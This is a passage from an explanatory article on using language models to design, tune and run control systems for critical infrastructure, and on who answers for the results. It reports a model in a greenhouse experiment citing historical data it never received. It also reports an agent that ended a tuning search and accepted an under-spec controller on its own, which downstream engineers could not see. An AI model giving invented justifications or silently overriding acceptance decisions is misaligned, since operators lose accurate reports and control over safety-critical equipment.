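# Responsibility and human oversight when language models help design and run critical control systems

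## What do language models do in the control systems of critical infrastructure?

A control system is the equipment and software that measure a physical process and adjust it to keep it at a target. Power stations, electricity grids, waterworks, chemical plants and large buildings depend on them. A mistake in a control system can injure people or cut off a city's power or water, so engineers design these systems conservatively and change them slowly. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained on enormous collections of writing and computer code, and produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Engineers have recently begun using language models to write control code, propose controller settings and trace faults, and at least one large grid operator uses them to review the day's planned outages.

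Who is responsible for the result depends on what the model produced, who looked at it, and whether anyone could still stop it. Judging this requires a basic understanding of how the control system works.

### Control loops and the equipment that runs them

A control loop repeatedly measures a quantity, compares it with a target, and acts on the difference. For example, in a room with an electric heater and a thermostat set to 21 °C, a sensor might read 19 °C. The controller subtracts the reading from the target, gets an error of 2 degrees, and sets the heater's power based on that error. The room warms, the sensor takes a new reading, and the calculation starts again.

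A cheap thermostat only switches the heater on and off. Industry mostly uses the PID controller, which calculates its output u from the error e, the error's accumulated sum and its rate of change:

u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

Suppose Kp is 20% of heater power per degree, the other two settings are zero, and the target is 21 °C. The heater runs at 40% when the room is at 19 °C and at 20% when it is at 20 °C. If holding the room at 20 °C on a cold day takes exactly 20% power, the temperature stays one degree below the target indefinitely. The integral term corrects this by adding up the error over time, which raises the power until the room reaches the target. The derivative term damps fast changes, and a PI controller leaves it out.

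Tuning means choosing the three K values, which engineers call gains. Dead time, the delay between a control action and the first measurable response, makes the choice hard. If warm air takes five minutes to reach the sensor in a living room, a controller with high gains keeps adding heat during that time based on out-of-date readings. The room gets too hot, the controller overcorrects, and the temperature may swing back and forth without ever settling. Similar swings in a boiler can wreck equipment.

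In a plant, the calculation often runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs control logic and sets outputs, commonly many times a second. Engineers program it in ladder logic, which looks like a wiring diagram for relays, or in structured text, which looks like an ordinary programming language. Supervisory systems sit above the PLCs. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) gathers data from scattered sites and sends commands back to them, while a distributed control system coordinates the many loops of a single plant. The control-room operator on shift uses these systems' screens to supervise the process.

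The only function of a safety instrumented system is to bring the process to a safe state when ordinary control fails, for instance by closing a fuel valve when pressure passes a limit. Engineers give it its own sensors, logic, and valves or breakers so that a mistake in the ordinary control logic does not also disable the protection.

The Purdue model, the usual way to classify this equipment, sorts it into levels from the physical process up to the office. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with US and foreign partner agencies, lists typical AI uses at each level.

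| Level | Equipment | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models, for example to detect anomalies locally |
| 2 | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including databases of past measurements | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to operators |
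| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for office workflows, analysis of plant data |

Levels 0 to 3 are roughly operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or act on physical equipment. According to CISA, language models are typically at levels 4 and 5. This fairly describes where the models run, but their output can reach lower levels. For example, PLC code that an engineer generates on an office laptop ends up at level 1.

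Much of what utilities call AI does not involve language models. CISA counts even ladder logic as AI of a kind, and plants have used older kinds of machine learning for years. Developers train these models on a plant's own measurements to do one thing, such as warn of a failing bearing, and the output is a number or a category. Grid foundation models are newer and easier to confuse with language models. Brookhaven National Laboratory's GridSearch uses one to screen thousands of places where a data centre might connect to the grid. According to R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*, developers trained the model on voltages, power and frequency, not on text. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven claims that such models can predict power flows up to a thousand times faster, but this is not evidence of how well a chatbot can interpret an operating procedure.

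A language model accepts a request in plain words about almost anything and returns text, code or an instruction to another program. Developers usually build some randomness into it, as CISA notes, so the same request can produce different answers. This makes the model harder to check by repeating a test, as control engineers do with other systems.

### What a model can contribute over a controller's life

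Automating even a simple process takes a lot of work. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) describe the usual sequence in *Large Language Models for Control*. Engineers select a mathematical model of the process, write down objectives and constraints, tune the controller, and then test it under disturbances. They typically have to repeat these steps when a pump ages or a new sensor is installed.

Work on a control system begins with a specification, which states what the system must do and which limits it must respect. At this stage, a language model mostly works with documents. It can summarise standards and old manuals, or draft requirements for an engineer to correct. EPRI Journal, the magazine of the US electricity industry's research institute, lists summarising technical documents, answering engineering questions and drafting procedures among the uses that utilities are exploring.

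In design, the engineer decides which measurement should drive which valve and what type of controller should connect them. In their survey of the field, *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) distinguish direct help with designing a controller from indirect help with the work around it. Indirect help is more modest and probably more common. It includes writing the skeleton of a simulation, turning test logs into a report, and checking whether the recorded data are rich enough to build a process model. That last task is easy to get wrong, because if the plant stayed steady at its target during the test, the data contain almost no information about how it responds.

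To tune a controller, an engineer typically opens a valve by a known amount, records how the process reacts and calculates the gains from the response curve. A language model can propose gains directly from a description of that curve or write a script that calculates them. The script is much easier to check because anyone can rerun it.

Vendors have focused most on the coding stage, and their products are described below. In the next stage, commissioning, staff load the program, confirm that every sensor and valve responds at the right address, and start the plant step by step. A model can configure devices in software and draft the test plan, but it cannot detect that an electrician has swapped two cables, so someone still has to check the wiring at the cabinet.

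Once the plant is running, a model can help the operator by summarising alarms, finding the right procedure or suggesting a next step. During maintenance, it can explain code whose author has retired and propose a fix. Any change to the program should then go through management of change, the plant's formal procedure for reviewing, approving and recording modifications.

### Three cases that need separate answers

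In offline use, the model helps during engineering, and someone installs its output as fixed logic. The model is not used while the plant runs. The programmable logic controller (PLC) executes the same instructions on every cycle, and engineers have had days or months to read, simulate and test them. A mistake they miss stays in the program, possibly for years, until certain conditions trigger it.

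In advisory use, the model gives a person information or a recommendation while the plant is running. Nothing happens until that person approves it, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. Every answer is new, so nobody can test it beforehand, and the person may have minutes or less to judge it.

In direct control, the model's output goes straight to the equipment. A person may watch and be able to stop an action (a human on the loop), but the action does not require their approval.

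Which case applies depends on whether a person checks the model's output before it reaches the machinery, and how much time that person has. Product names are a poor guide to this. Vendors and researchers use "agent" for software that carries out several steps by itself, but an agent may only fill in a report overnight.

### Offline use: code generators and planning tools

Siemens put its Eigen Engineering Agent on sale on 20 April 2026 (Siemens, 2026). The agent connects to TIA Portal, the software in which engineers program Siemens PLCs, where it writes PLC code, builds operator screens and configures devices. It checks its output against the project's requirements and repeats the work until the result is ready for an engineer to review. Siemens reports pilots with over 100 companies in 19 countries and says that the agent completes workflows two to five times faster than manual work, with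 "up to 80 percent higher solution quality". The company does not define quality or say how it measured it, so the figure is best read as advertising. The customers it names build factory lines and metalworking plant, and none is a utility. Waterworks and power stations use PLCs too, but the announcement does not show that any of them has installed generated code.

Other large vendors offer similar tools. According to Healthcare Packaging's *Rockwell Automation's FactoryTalk Design Studio Adds Generative AI Copilot*, Rockwell Automation's assistant runs on OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud, generates and explains ladder logic, and helps with troubleshooting. Rockwell Automation (2026) also announced that it would work with Microsoft to demonstrate AI agents for designing factory automation at the Hannover trade fair where Siemens launched its agent. Schneider Electric has also built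 on OpenAI's models. In Packaging World's *AI Co-Pilot Added to Schneider Electric's and Siemens's PLC Programming Suites*, a company representative said that all generated code goes into a simulator first. The same representative wanted to replace the cloud service with a small model that runs on the controller. That would physically place a language model at level 1, though it would not necessarily control anything.

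Two of the larger announcements among utilities concern planning rather than running the grid. Before a new power station or data centre can connect, engineers have to study how it would affect the network, and in the United States these interconnection studies have been backlogged for years. PJM, which runs the transmission grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia, uses a tool called HyperQ from Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* describes an agentic tool that goes through applications of up to 6,000 pages in minutes and flags errors. PJM received 811 proposals in the first round of its reformed interconnection process and accepted 715 for study. It is not yet clear how much HyperQ helped. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted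 Into First Cycle of Reformed Interconnection* (2026) says only that PJM will evaluate the tool's impact as the round proceeds.

Duke Energy, a large US utility, worked with Amazon Web Services (AWS) on agents that prepare data for the same sort of study and run the steps in order. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports AWS's figure that data preparation fell from about two weeks to hours. Conventional simulation software does the physics, and Duke's engineers direct the studies and make the final decisions. An error in this work cannot open a breaker, but it could distort a plan years before anyone builds anything.

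### Advisory use: the control room

The clearest current example is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid. Owners who want to take a generator or line out of service for maintenance submit an outage request to CAISO. Each request needs checking because a wrong date or missing detail can give operators a false picture of the grid. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) reported the start of a generative AI pilot in July 2025 and called it the first such deployment by a US grid operator.

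In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, who work at CAISO, describe a tool for reviewing maintenance requests. A reviewer might ask which requests could limit a certain transmission path tomorrow. The software searches past requests and operating procedures, then gives the relevant passages to the language model, which writes an answer with references. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes the model less likely to invent information because it ties the answer to documents the reviewer can open. The tool also looks for anomalies in new requests and recommends next steps, but operators make the final decision.

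Khuhro, a senior vice president of OATI, which sells the system, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that it had moved into production by mid-2026. CAISO's coordination area, which covers much of the western United States, receives more than 500 generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day, and reviewing them takes around 40 hours of analyst time. Each night, the agents now go through the roughly 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and leave a report for the morning. Events can trigger some of the agents automatically, but only to run analysis. These figures measure volume and speed. Khuhro gives no rate for missed problems, which matter more, but a panel that OATI convened recommended comparing the agents' output with classical methods and keeping people in the loop as a second line of defence.

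Most other control-room work is still in laboratories. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies, described its eGridGPT project in 2024 as the first research effort to bring language models into the grid control room for decision making. By June 2026 the project had an alarm dashboard that runs on a local machine. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi 2026) lists what keeps such tools out of real control rooms, including confidentiality agreements that leave developers without training data and security rules that, in Choi's shorthand, mean no cloud. However, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) told the OATI panel that researchers had already demonstrated ways to build compliant control-room applications in the cloud.

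GridMind, a system from Argonne National Laboratory, uses language models to coordinate specialised programs, such as one for scheduling generators and one for simulating hurricane damage. Those programs, not the language model, produce the numbers. *GridMind* reports consistently correct results on standard test grids with several models, including GPT-5. These grids are published data sets, so the results don't show how well the system would work on a busy night shift with a faulty sensor.

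PNNL divides the work in a similar way. Its researcher Alex Anderson told the same panel that language models write code well but use data types that do not exist and sometimes fail to follow instructions. PNNL's agents therefore call conventional power-flow solvers, which calculate voltages and currents from physics. Before recommending an action, the agents also rerun the standard check of what happens if a line fails. In 2026 the laboratory also began a partnership with AWS on what it calls neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned pattern recognition with explicit knowledge of the grid. AZoM reports that the tests will take place in PNNL's own operations centre, a research facility.

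The US Department of Energy added to this research in July 2026, when it announced 278 projects under its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. Several concern the grid. According to the trade magazine POWER, nearly all the awards are for Phase I, which tests whether an idea merits more money. The project closest to use in a control room is led by Siemens Energy, with the Orlando Utilities Commission among its partners. Its software would generate and rank options for switching lines in and out to relieve congestion. Although the project's title includes "Autonomous Topology Control", the company says that operators will review every recommendation before it is carried out. Siemens Energy mentions AI but does not specify a language model. PNNL's grid award, for physics-informed AI that analyses very fast electrical disturbances, does not appear to involve one either.

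Some uses are closely related to control-room work but outside it. Southern California Edison plans a language-model tool for staff who deal with faults in its telecom equipment, according to DISTRIBUTECH's *How Generative AI Can Enhance Utility Network Operations Centers* (2026). Record-keeping is one reason utilities hesitate to go further. An expert cited in Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

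### Direct control: a greenhouse the size of a box

None of the utilities and vendors above reports letting a language model issue commands to a live plant. Other kinds of AI already act without human approval. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* discusses software that automatically adjusts the heating and cooling of commercial buildings, but does not describe it as a language model. The evidence on language models comes from experiments, and the one by Rasheed and colleagues shows how such control works in practice.

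In one experiment, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, controlled the temperature in an acrylic greenhouse measuring 50 by 50 by 60 centimetres, which held a plant, a 100-watt heater and a fan. The model received the target, current and outside temperatures in a prompt, and returned a heater setting between 0 and 1 and an on or off setting for the fan. One version used only this prompt. Others also let the model query a database of earlier runs or test candidate settings on a predictive model of the greenhouse. All versions followed the target temperature, though some oscillated near it, and none was best on both accuracy and economy. Plain-language instructions in the prompt could also change the objective. An instruction to use the fan less reduced fan use, but sometimes increased the temperature error.

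In one run, the greenhouse was at 28.4 °C, the target was 31.0 °C, and the database query for past measurements failed. The model still produced a command, setting the heater to 0.75 and turning the fan on, and justified it by "historical data" that it had never received. The fan draws in outside air, which was at 22.6 °C. On the paper's simple heat balance, without its learned correction, the fan at full flow would remove roughly 130 watts while the heater supplied 75, so the command would have cooled a greenhouse that needed warming. The researchers point out that a quick look at the log is enough to spot the failure. Under direct control, however, the command takes effect before anyone reads the log.

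### The parties, and three words for what they owe

Responsibility is a task or duty that someone holds before anything happens. Accountability is having to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to suffer a penalty for it. Different people can hold each of these. An engineer may be responsible for testing a pump's code, the water company's director may be accountable to the public when the pump floods a street, and an equipment maker may be liable for the damage.

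Seven parties are typically involved. The model developer trains the language model, as OpenAI does for Rockwell's assistant. The equipment vendor sells the controllers and the programming software, which now often includes an assistant. The system integrator assembles, programs and commissions the control system for the asset owner, the organisation that owns or runs the infrastructure. Engineers at any of these companies do the design, checking and approval. The control-room operator takes over once the plant is running, and the regulator writes and enforces the rules that the others must follow. In offline use, a vendor's assistant built on a developer's model may produce code that an integrator's engineer accepts, and the operator who inherits that code may never learn that a language model was involved. In advisory use, the operator knows, because the recommendation appears on the screen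 and the operator decides what to do next.

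## What goes wrong when a language model designs, tunes or maintains a controller?

Some control code from language models does not run, but this does little harm because an engineer finds out in seconds. The more serious errors are in settings and programs that pass a test and fail later, for example when a pipe carries less water than usual or a gripper closes a little slowly.

### How a model tunes a control loop

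The simplest way to tune a control loop with a language model is to describe the loop and ask for gains. The prompt gives the current gains, the dead time, and how the process responded to a change of target, for instance that it overshot by 45% and kept oscillating. The model returns three numbers, and the answer looks the same whether it calculated them or produced numbers that resemble examples it has seen.

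The alternative is to let the model try again. A program loads the proposed gains into a simulated control loop, measures the response and sends the result back to the model with a request for better gains. This repeats until the response meets the criteria or the process reaches its limit on rounds.

*A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (Shou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 200 simulated processes with dead time. Each process started with a badly tuned controller. To pass, the response had to settle within 5% of the target, overshoot it by less than 15%, and end up less than 1% away from it. On the first attempt, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus found acceptable gains for 71% of the processes and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 56.5%. With up to seven more rounds of feedback, the figures rose to 83% and 77%, but the models still failed to find acceptable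 gains for about one process in five.

A correct answer can reveal little about how a model reached it. Without special training, Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, succeeded on 31 of the 200 processes, but in 25 of those its gains exactly matched one of the examples in the prompt. When its first answer failed, it almost always repeated the same numbers in every later round. After the researchers trained it on 40,000 simulated tuning records and rewarded it for stable, accurate responses, its first-attempt success rate rose to 94%, well above that of the large models.

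The training answers came from internal model control, a method from the 1980s that calculates gains from a mathematical model of the process. In the four cases that Shou and colleagues present in detail, this method produced a smaller accumulated error than either large language model. The comparison is a little unfair because the formula used the process model, while the language models were given only the dead time and a description of the response. Still, a utility that already has a good process model has little reason to use a language model to choose gains.

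An engineer also can't rely on the prompt to keep the gains safe. When the researchers gave DeepSeek examples of aggressive tuning, its gains for two processes caused overshoots of 46% and 17%, and only the acceptance test blocked those gains.

Acceptance tests differ so much that a success rate means little without the pass mark. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design*, gave six models three rounds each to design controllers for 132 simulated mechanical systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94.8% of trials, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 90.4%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 58.0% and the open model Qwen3.5 in 50.0%. To pass, a controller had to keep the output within 2% of the target during the last second of the simulation, but it could overshoot the target by up to 100% before then. Under the same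 rule, the water in a tank with a target level of 5 metres could rise to 10 metres. Zhou and colleagues describe their criteria as a feasibility screen, not as safety verification.

The language models succeeded less often with PID controllers (63% on average) than with sliding-mode controllers (81%), which calculate their output from a mathematical model of the system. The researchers suggest this may be because a sliding-mode design gives the language model a formula to fill in, while PID tuning requires a search for numbers that work.

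They also compared the best model, GPT-5.5, with the worst, Qwen, on the systems with four or more independently moving parts. Qwen's controllers almost never became unstable, but 68% of them came to rest too far from the target because their gains were too small. Anyone who looked at the result would notice this error. GPT-5.5 chose much larger gains and capped the controller's output in 98% of its designs. This worked well in a simulation that matched the prompt's description exactly. Real equipment matches its description less closely, and large gains leave less margin for the mismatch.

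Some tuning systems do test for this. *AgenticControl* (Narimani and Emami, 2025) divides the work among several language-model agents. One proposes gains, a simulator tests them, another agent criticises the result, and two more decide whether to continue. Once the controller works under normal conditions, the system tests it with sensor noise, disturbances and errors in the assumed properties of the equipment. For an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it, the agents tuned a PID controller for 44 rounds without meeting all the targets. They then switched to another type of controller, whose mean squared error of 0.2531 almost equalled the 0.2529 from a standard optimal-control calculation.

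The agents took 27 rounds to choose a single gain for an electric motor's controller. The agent that decides when to stop then ended the search, although the controller still missed some of its targets. An engineer normally decides whether to accept a controller that falls short of its specification, but here a program decided. An engineer who received only the final gain would not know that the program had made this decision.

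Almost all of this evidence comes from simulation. Zhou and colleagues' only test outside simulation used a small robotic arm, which a specially trained model tuned successfully in all three trials. Shou and colleagues say their results do not show that the method is ready for a plant, because they did not test limits on valves and motors, measurement noise, or differences between the simulated and the real process. They also describe a water-tank experiment by Wen and colleagues in which a language model failed to control the tank directly. When the model only adjusted the gains of a PID controller, control improved under normal conditions, but the adjustments became erratic when a sensor's readings drifted.

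### A worked example: the setting that passes its test

This invented example uses standard arithmetic. Water flows past a heater and along a pipe to a temperature sensor. Raising the heater's power by 1% eventually raises the temperature by 2 degrees, so the process gain is 2. The time constant is 60 seconds, so the temperature completes about 63% of its change within 60 seconds of starting to respond. The dead time is 10 seconds, the time the water takes to reach the sensor.

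A PI controller runs the heater:

u = Kc · (e + (1/60) · ∫e dt)

Kc is the controller gain. The integral time is 60 seconds, which is how long the integral term takes to grow as large as the proportional term under a constant error. An engineer asks a language model for a Kc that gives a fast response, and the model proposes 2.4.

To find out how close the loop is to instability, imagine a small temperature swing that travels around it, from the sensor through the controller and heater and back to the sensor. Slow swings come back larger and fast ones come back smaller. At one frequency in between, the crossover frequency, a swing comes back the same size. Because the integral time equals the time constant here, the two cancel out and leave a simple formula:

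crossover frequency = 2 · Kc / 60 radians per second

The swing also comes back late. If it is half a cycle late, or 180 degrees, the controller's corrections arrive when the temperature is already moving the other way, and they keep the swing going. The phase margin is the number of degrees left before this happens. In this loop, integral action uses up 90 of the 180 degrees and dead time uses up some of the rest:

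phase margin = 90° − crossover frequency · dead time · (180° / π)

The last factor converts radians to degrees. With Kc = 2.4, the crossover frequency is 0.08 radians per second. Ten seconds of dead time reduces the phase margin by 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees, to 44 degrees.

The engineer tests the controller by raising the target. The temperature reaches the new target in about 23 seconds, overshoots by 30%, and stays within 5% of the target after about 70 seconds. With a more cautious Kc of 1.5, the temperature takes 37 seconds to get there and overshoots by only 4%. An engineer who wanted speed and could accept the overshoot might well choose 2.4.

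At night, people use less water and the flow through the pipe halves. The water now takes 20 seconds to reach the sensor. (In a real system, the gain and time constant would change as well, but the example keeps them fixed.)

| Kc | Crossover frequency | Phase margin, 10 s dead time | Phase margin, 20 s dead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.08 rad/s | 44° | −2° |
| 1.5 | 0.05 rad/s | 61° | 33° |

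With a negative margin, each swing is larger than the last, until the heater alternates between full power and off. With Kc = 1.5, the temperature now overshoots by about half but still settles. The faster controller becomes unstable once the dead time reaches 19.6 seconds. The engineer can't read that limit from the curve of the 10-second test, and has to calculate the margin or repeat the test with a longer delay.

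Kc = 2.4 would have failed Shou and colleagues' 15% limit on overshoot, even though their test never changes the dead time. It would pass Zhou and colleagues' 100% limit if the controller had enough time to settle. A tired engineer could also have chosen 2.4, but an engineer who calculates a gain has to assume a dead time, and a colleague can ask what it was. A language model that returns only a number may not have used a dead time to produce it.

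### Control code on a simulated plant

Much of the code in a PLC puts actions in order rather than dealing with gains, so that a gripper closes before the lift rises and two machines do not enter the same space. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models write such code, using closed-loop simulation. After every cycle of the program, the simulator moves the devices and workpieces according to the code's outputs, then calculates the sensor readings that the code receives next.

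The researchers derived 100 tasks from 2,201 project files, drawings, manuals and other documents for real manufacturing equipment. Half the tasks involve moving equipment into position and half involve handling workpieces. An easy task involves a single function, such as gripping a product. A medium task combines several functions of one job, and a hard task involves separate jobs that compete for the same equipment. Each program runs under several conditions, such as a slower gripper or a different starting position, all within the ranges given in the task description, for a total of 473 cases.

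Kim and colleagues count a case as a success if the plant reaches the required state before the deadline, with the required events in the right order, and stays in that state for as long as the task demands. A signal from the program that it has finished is not enough. They record safety violations separately, including conflicting commands, prohibited movements, and operating a device without its interlock, a condition that must hold before the device may act. A successful case can therefore include a safety violation, as did 16 of GPT-5.5's 889 successes and 71 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 758.

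The tasks are solvable, since the researchers' reference programs succeeded in all 473 cases without a violation. The researchers also wrote 542 programs with deliberate faults, and the evaluator caught the intended fault in every one.

Each of six language models then wrote three programs per task, each in a single reply, with no tools and no chance to run or revise the code. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96% of easy cases, 84.09% of medium cases and 24.51% of hard ones. Its programs broke safety rules in less than 2% of cases on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they did so in 65% of motion cases and 32% of material-handling cases.

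| Model | Success, all cases | Safety violations, hard motion tasks | Safety violations, hard handling tasks | Failure or violation after passing the initial check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | 65.1% | 32.2% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.2% | 75.0% | 32.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% | 63.0% | 54.8% | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.2% | 72.5% | 53.1% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 46.9% |
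| GPT-4o | 2.2% | 37.5% | 57.1% | 87.7% |

The violation rates cover only programs that ran, and most of GPT-4o's programs for hard motion tasks never started, so its comparatively low rate on those tasks is not evidence of safety. Coordination between jobs may not be the only reason for the sharp drop on hard tasks, because hard motion tasks also average 128 input and output signals, compared with 9 for easy ones.

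The last column of the table matters most to anyone who has to approve such code. The initial check confirms that the program has the right structure, declares its inputs and outputs correctly and does not try to overwrite a sensor reading. GPT-5.5's programs passed it in 1,393 of 1,419 cases, but 520 of those then failed the task, broke a safety rule or both. The check is light, but a compiler did not do much better. In one variant of the experiment, the widely used industrial compiler CODESYS accepted the programs for 94 tasks, and about 40% of the cases with those programs still ended in failure or a violation.

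Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gripper and a lift. The program commands the gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then commands the lift to rise. If the gripper is slow, even within its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece. A reader can easily miss the mistake because the commands are in the right order. The program should have waited for the sensor that confirms the grip. The researchers' instructions to the models included a warning that a command does not prove that the physical action has finished. As in the heater example, the program relies on an assumption about timing that is usually true.

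More than 70% of the failures and violations involved a missed deadline, and most of these programs seem unlikely ever to have finished. Kim and colleagues doubled the time allowed for the final result to check whether the programs were just slow, but no model's success rate rose by more than 1.4 percentage points.

The researchers also tried four published methods that combine the model with planning, compilers, automatic repair or formal verification, which proves mathematically that code has certain properties. Using GPT-5.5, the methods succeeded in 53% to 63% of cases, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5 alone in the matching run. None received feedback from the plant simulation. The tuning studies suggest that such feedback would help, but this experiment did not test it.

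One of these methods, Agents4PLC, uses a language model to write both the program and the properties that the program must satisfy. In one task, the program had to open a gripper to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor switched on once the receiver held the workpiece. The generated code took this signal to mean that the receiver was ready, and waited for it before opening the gripper. The signal could only come after the gripper opened, so the gripper stayed closed until the end of the simulation. The program passed verification because the generated properties contained the same misreading.

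Agents4PLC's verification was useful. The programs that passed it covered 11 tasks, succeeded in 37 of 40 cases and broke no safety rules. The gripper program failed in three cases, so it probably accounts for all three failures. But the verifier could not detect that the code and the properties were based on the same misunderstanding of the sensor. A person who writes the properties from the original specification, without seeing the generated code, would have a better chance of catching the error.

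These percentages do not apply directly to a waterworks. The tasks come from factory equipment, and nobody has compared the simulated plant with measurements from real machines. The tested version of GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and newer models may do better. Engineers also rarely install a model's first reply, so the results are best read as the error rate of a first draft. They are still worrying because many of the faulty drafts looked acceptable.

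### Finding faults and explaining them

After commissioning, a language model can help to diagnose equipment faults. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies on heating, ventilation and air conditioning. In one of them, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on a standard set of data from air-handling units, the machines that heat, cool and circulate a building's air. The model identified only 29.5% of faults at first, but nearly all of them after further training on labelled examples. It also scored above 98% on air-handling units from another data set.

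However, the trained model did not carry over to other equipment. Zhang and colleagues had to train it separately for chillers and for the devices that regulate airflow to individual rooms to reach similar accuracy. A maintenance manager who saw only the first score could reasonably expect the model to work on chillers too.

Labelling a fault is also easier than explaining it. A model can label a fault by picking from a fixed list, but to explain it, the model has to work out which event led to which, and the technician needs this to choose a repair. Neubauer and colleagues name inconsistent reasoning despite high accuracy as a recurring problem in fault diagnosis. They also warn about heat pumps, which none of the studies covered. A heat pump that defrosts itself produces readings unlike a chiller's, so a model that draws on chiller data may give a plausible explanation that is physically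 wrong.

Faults that involve a chain of causes seem to be especially hard for language models to diagnose. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested 29 models on choosing maintenance actions for industrial equipment, and all of them got the same 144 of the 5,180 questions wrong. The correct diagnosis in these questions often involved several steps, such as a faulty sensor that makes a compressor switch on and off repeatedly. If a technician is told to replace the compressor, the expensive new one will do the same because the sensor is still faulty.

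Models also struggle when they have to gather the evidence themselves. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026), 12 models had to identify the fault in a simulated appliance by reading its sensors and trying out actions. Only one was right more than 60% of the time, and three did about as well as, or worse than, a simple strategy of guessing and ruling out wrong answers. Some open models often ran out of time, apparently because they lost track of what they had already done. A prompt that kept a record for them improved their results considerably, so better software around the model may be enough to fix this part of the problem.

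The strongest evidence in the models' favour is in *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (2026), which tested four models on a digital twin, a software replica of a real system of computing nodes in racks. Claude Opus 4.7 found the root cause in all 90 runs. The researchers also scored whether each model cited the right evidence. All four models gave complete and correct diagnoses in at least 70% of runs when the decisive clue was in one place. Opus 4.7 still reached 90% when the models had to combine clues from several places, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped to 63% and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to 10%.

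The best language models can diagnose causes, at least when the evidence is in the files they read. Diagnosis is harder in a real plant, where records may be missing, manuals may be outdated and the sensors themselves may be the fault. A utility that runs a small model on its own computers for security reasons should not expect it to perform as well as a much larger one.

### The incident record

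All the failures described above happened in simulations, laboratories or tests on recorded data. None of these studies reports a case in which a language model's code or advice caused an outage, an injury or damage to infrastructure.

This is weak evidence that the practice is safe, because few of these systems have been in service. Only four of the 66 studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed included a trial in a real building, and none reported sustained use. In electricity, CAISO's outage-review tool is in production, but it cannot switch any equipment.

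It could also be hard to recognise that a language model contributed to an incident. Suppose an integrator installs the heater controller with Kc = 2.4, and two winters later the temperature starts to swing on a night of unusually low flow. The investigators find that the gain was too high and report a tuning error. Their report will not mention a language model unless somebody recorded that one had proposed the gain.

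## Can a model be responsible, and can responsibility go missing?

If the investigators found that a language model had proposed the heater's gain, they could truthfully say that the model helped cause the fault. But a model owns nothing, so it can't pay for the damage, and nobody can fine it, dismiss it or take away its licence. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but that is closer to replacing a faulty valve than to punishing anyone.

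It is less obvious that a model can't answer for its reasons. Matthias writes in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that calling people responsible can mean that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or that others may fairly react to them with resentment, gratitude, censure or praise. A language model does produce explanations on request, often fluent ones, but they are also generated text and may not describe what led to the answer. The model in the greenhouse experiment justified its command with historical data it had never received. An engineer can invent a justification too, but colleagues can find out what the engineer knew, and the engineer can lose their job for inventing it.

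Courts routinely hold companies to account, though a company has no mind of its own either. Unlike a model, a company has assets to pay with and directors who can explain and change its decisions. A legislature could in principle give a machine legal personality and a fund to pay claims from, and the European Parliament proposed a form of electronic personhood for robots in 2017. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) warn in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that such schemes may draw attention away from the people who could have prevented the harm.

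It can still make sense to call a model responsible for a task. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished four senses of responsibility: causing an outcome, having a role with duties, having the capacity to understand and follow those duties, and being liable for a failure. A model can cause an outcome, and an engineer can give it a role in a limited sense. "The model is responsible for summarising alarms" should then mean that someone has assigned this step to the model, defined what a correct summary contains, and answers for the decision to assign it. If the sentence also means that nobody else reads the alarms, the plant has given up a check and should say so.

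### Matthias's argument

Matthias, a philosopher, asked whether people remain responsible when machines learn. He starts with ordinary products. If someone burns down a house while using a candle normally, the user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to do that. His argument then runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
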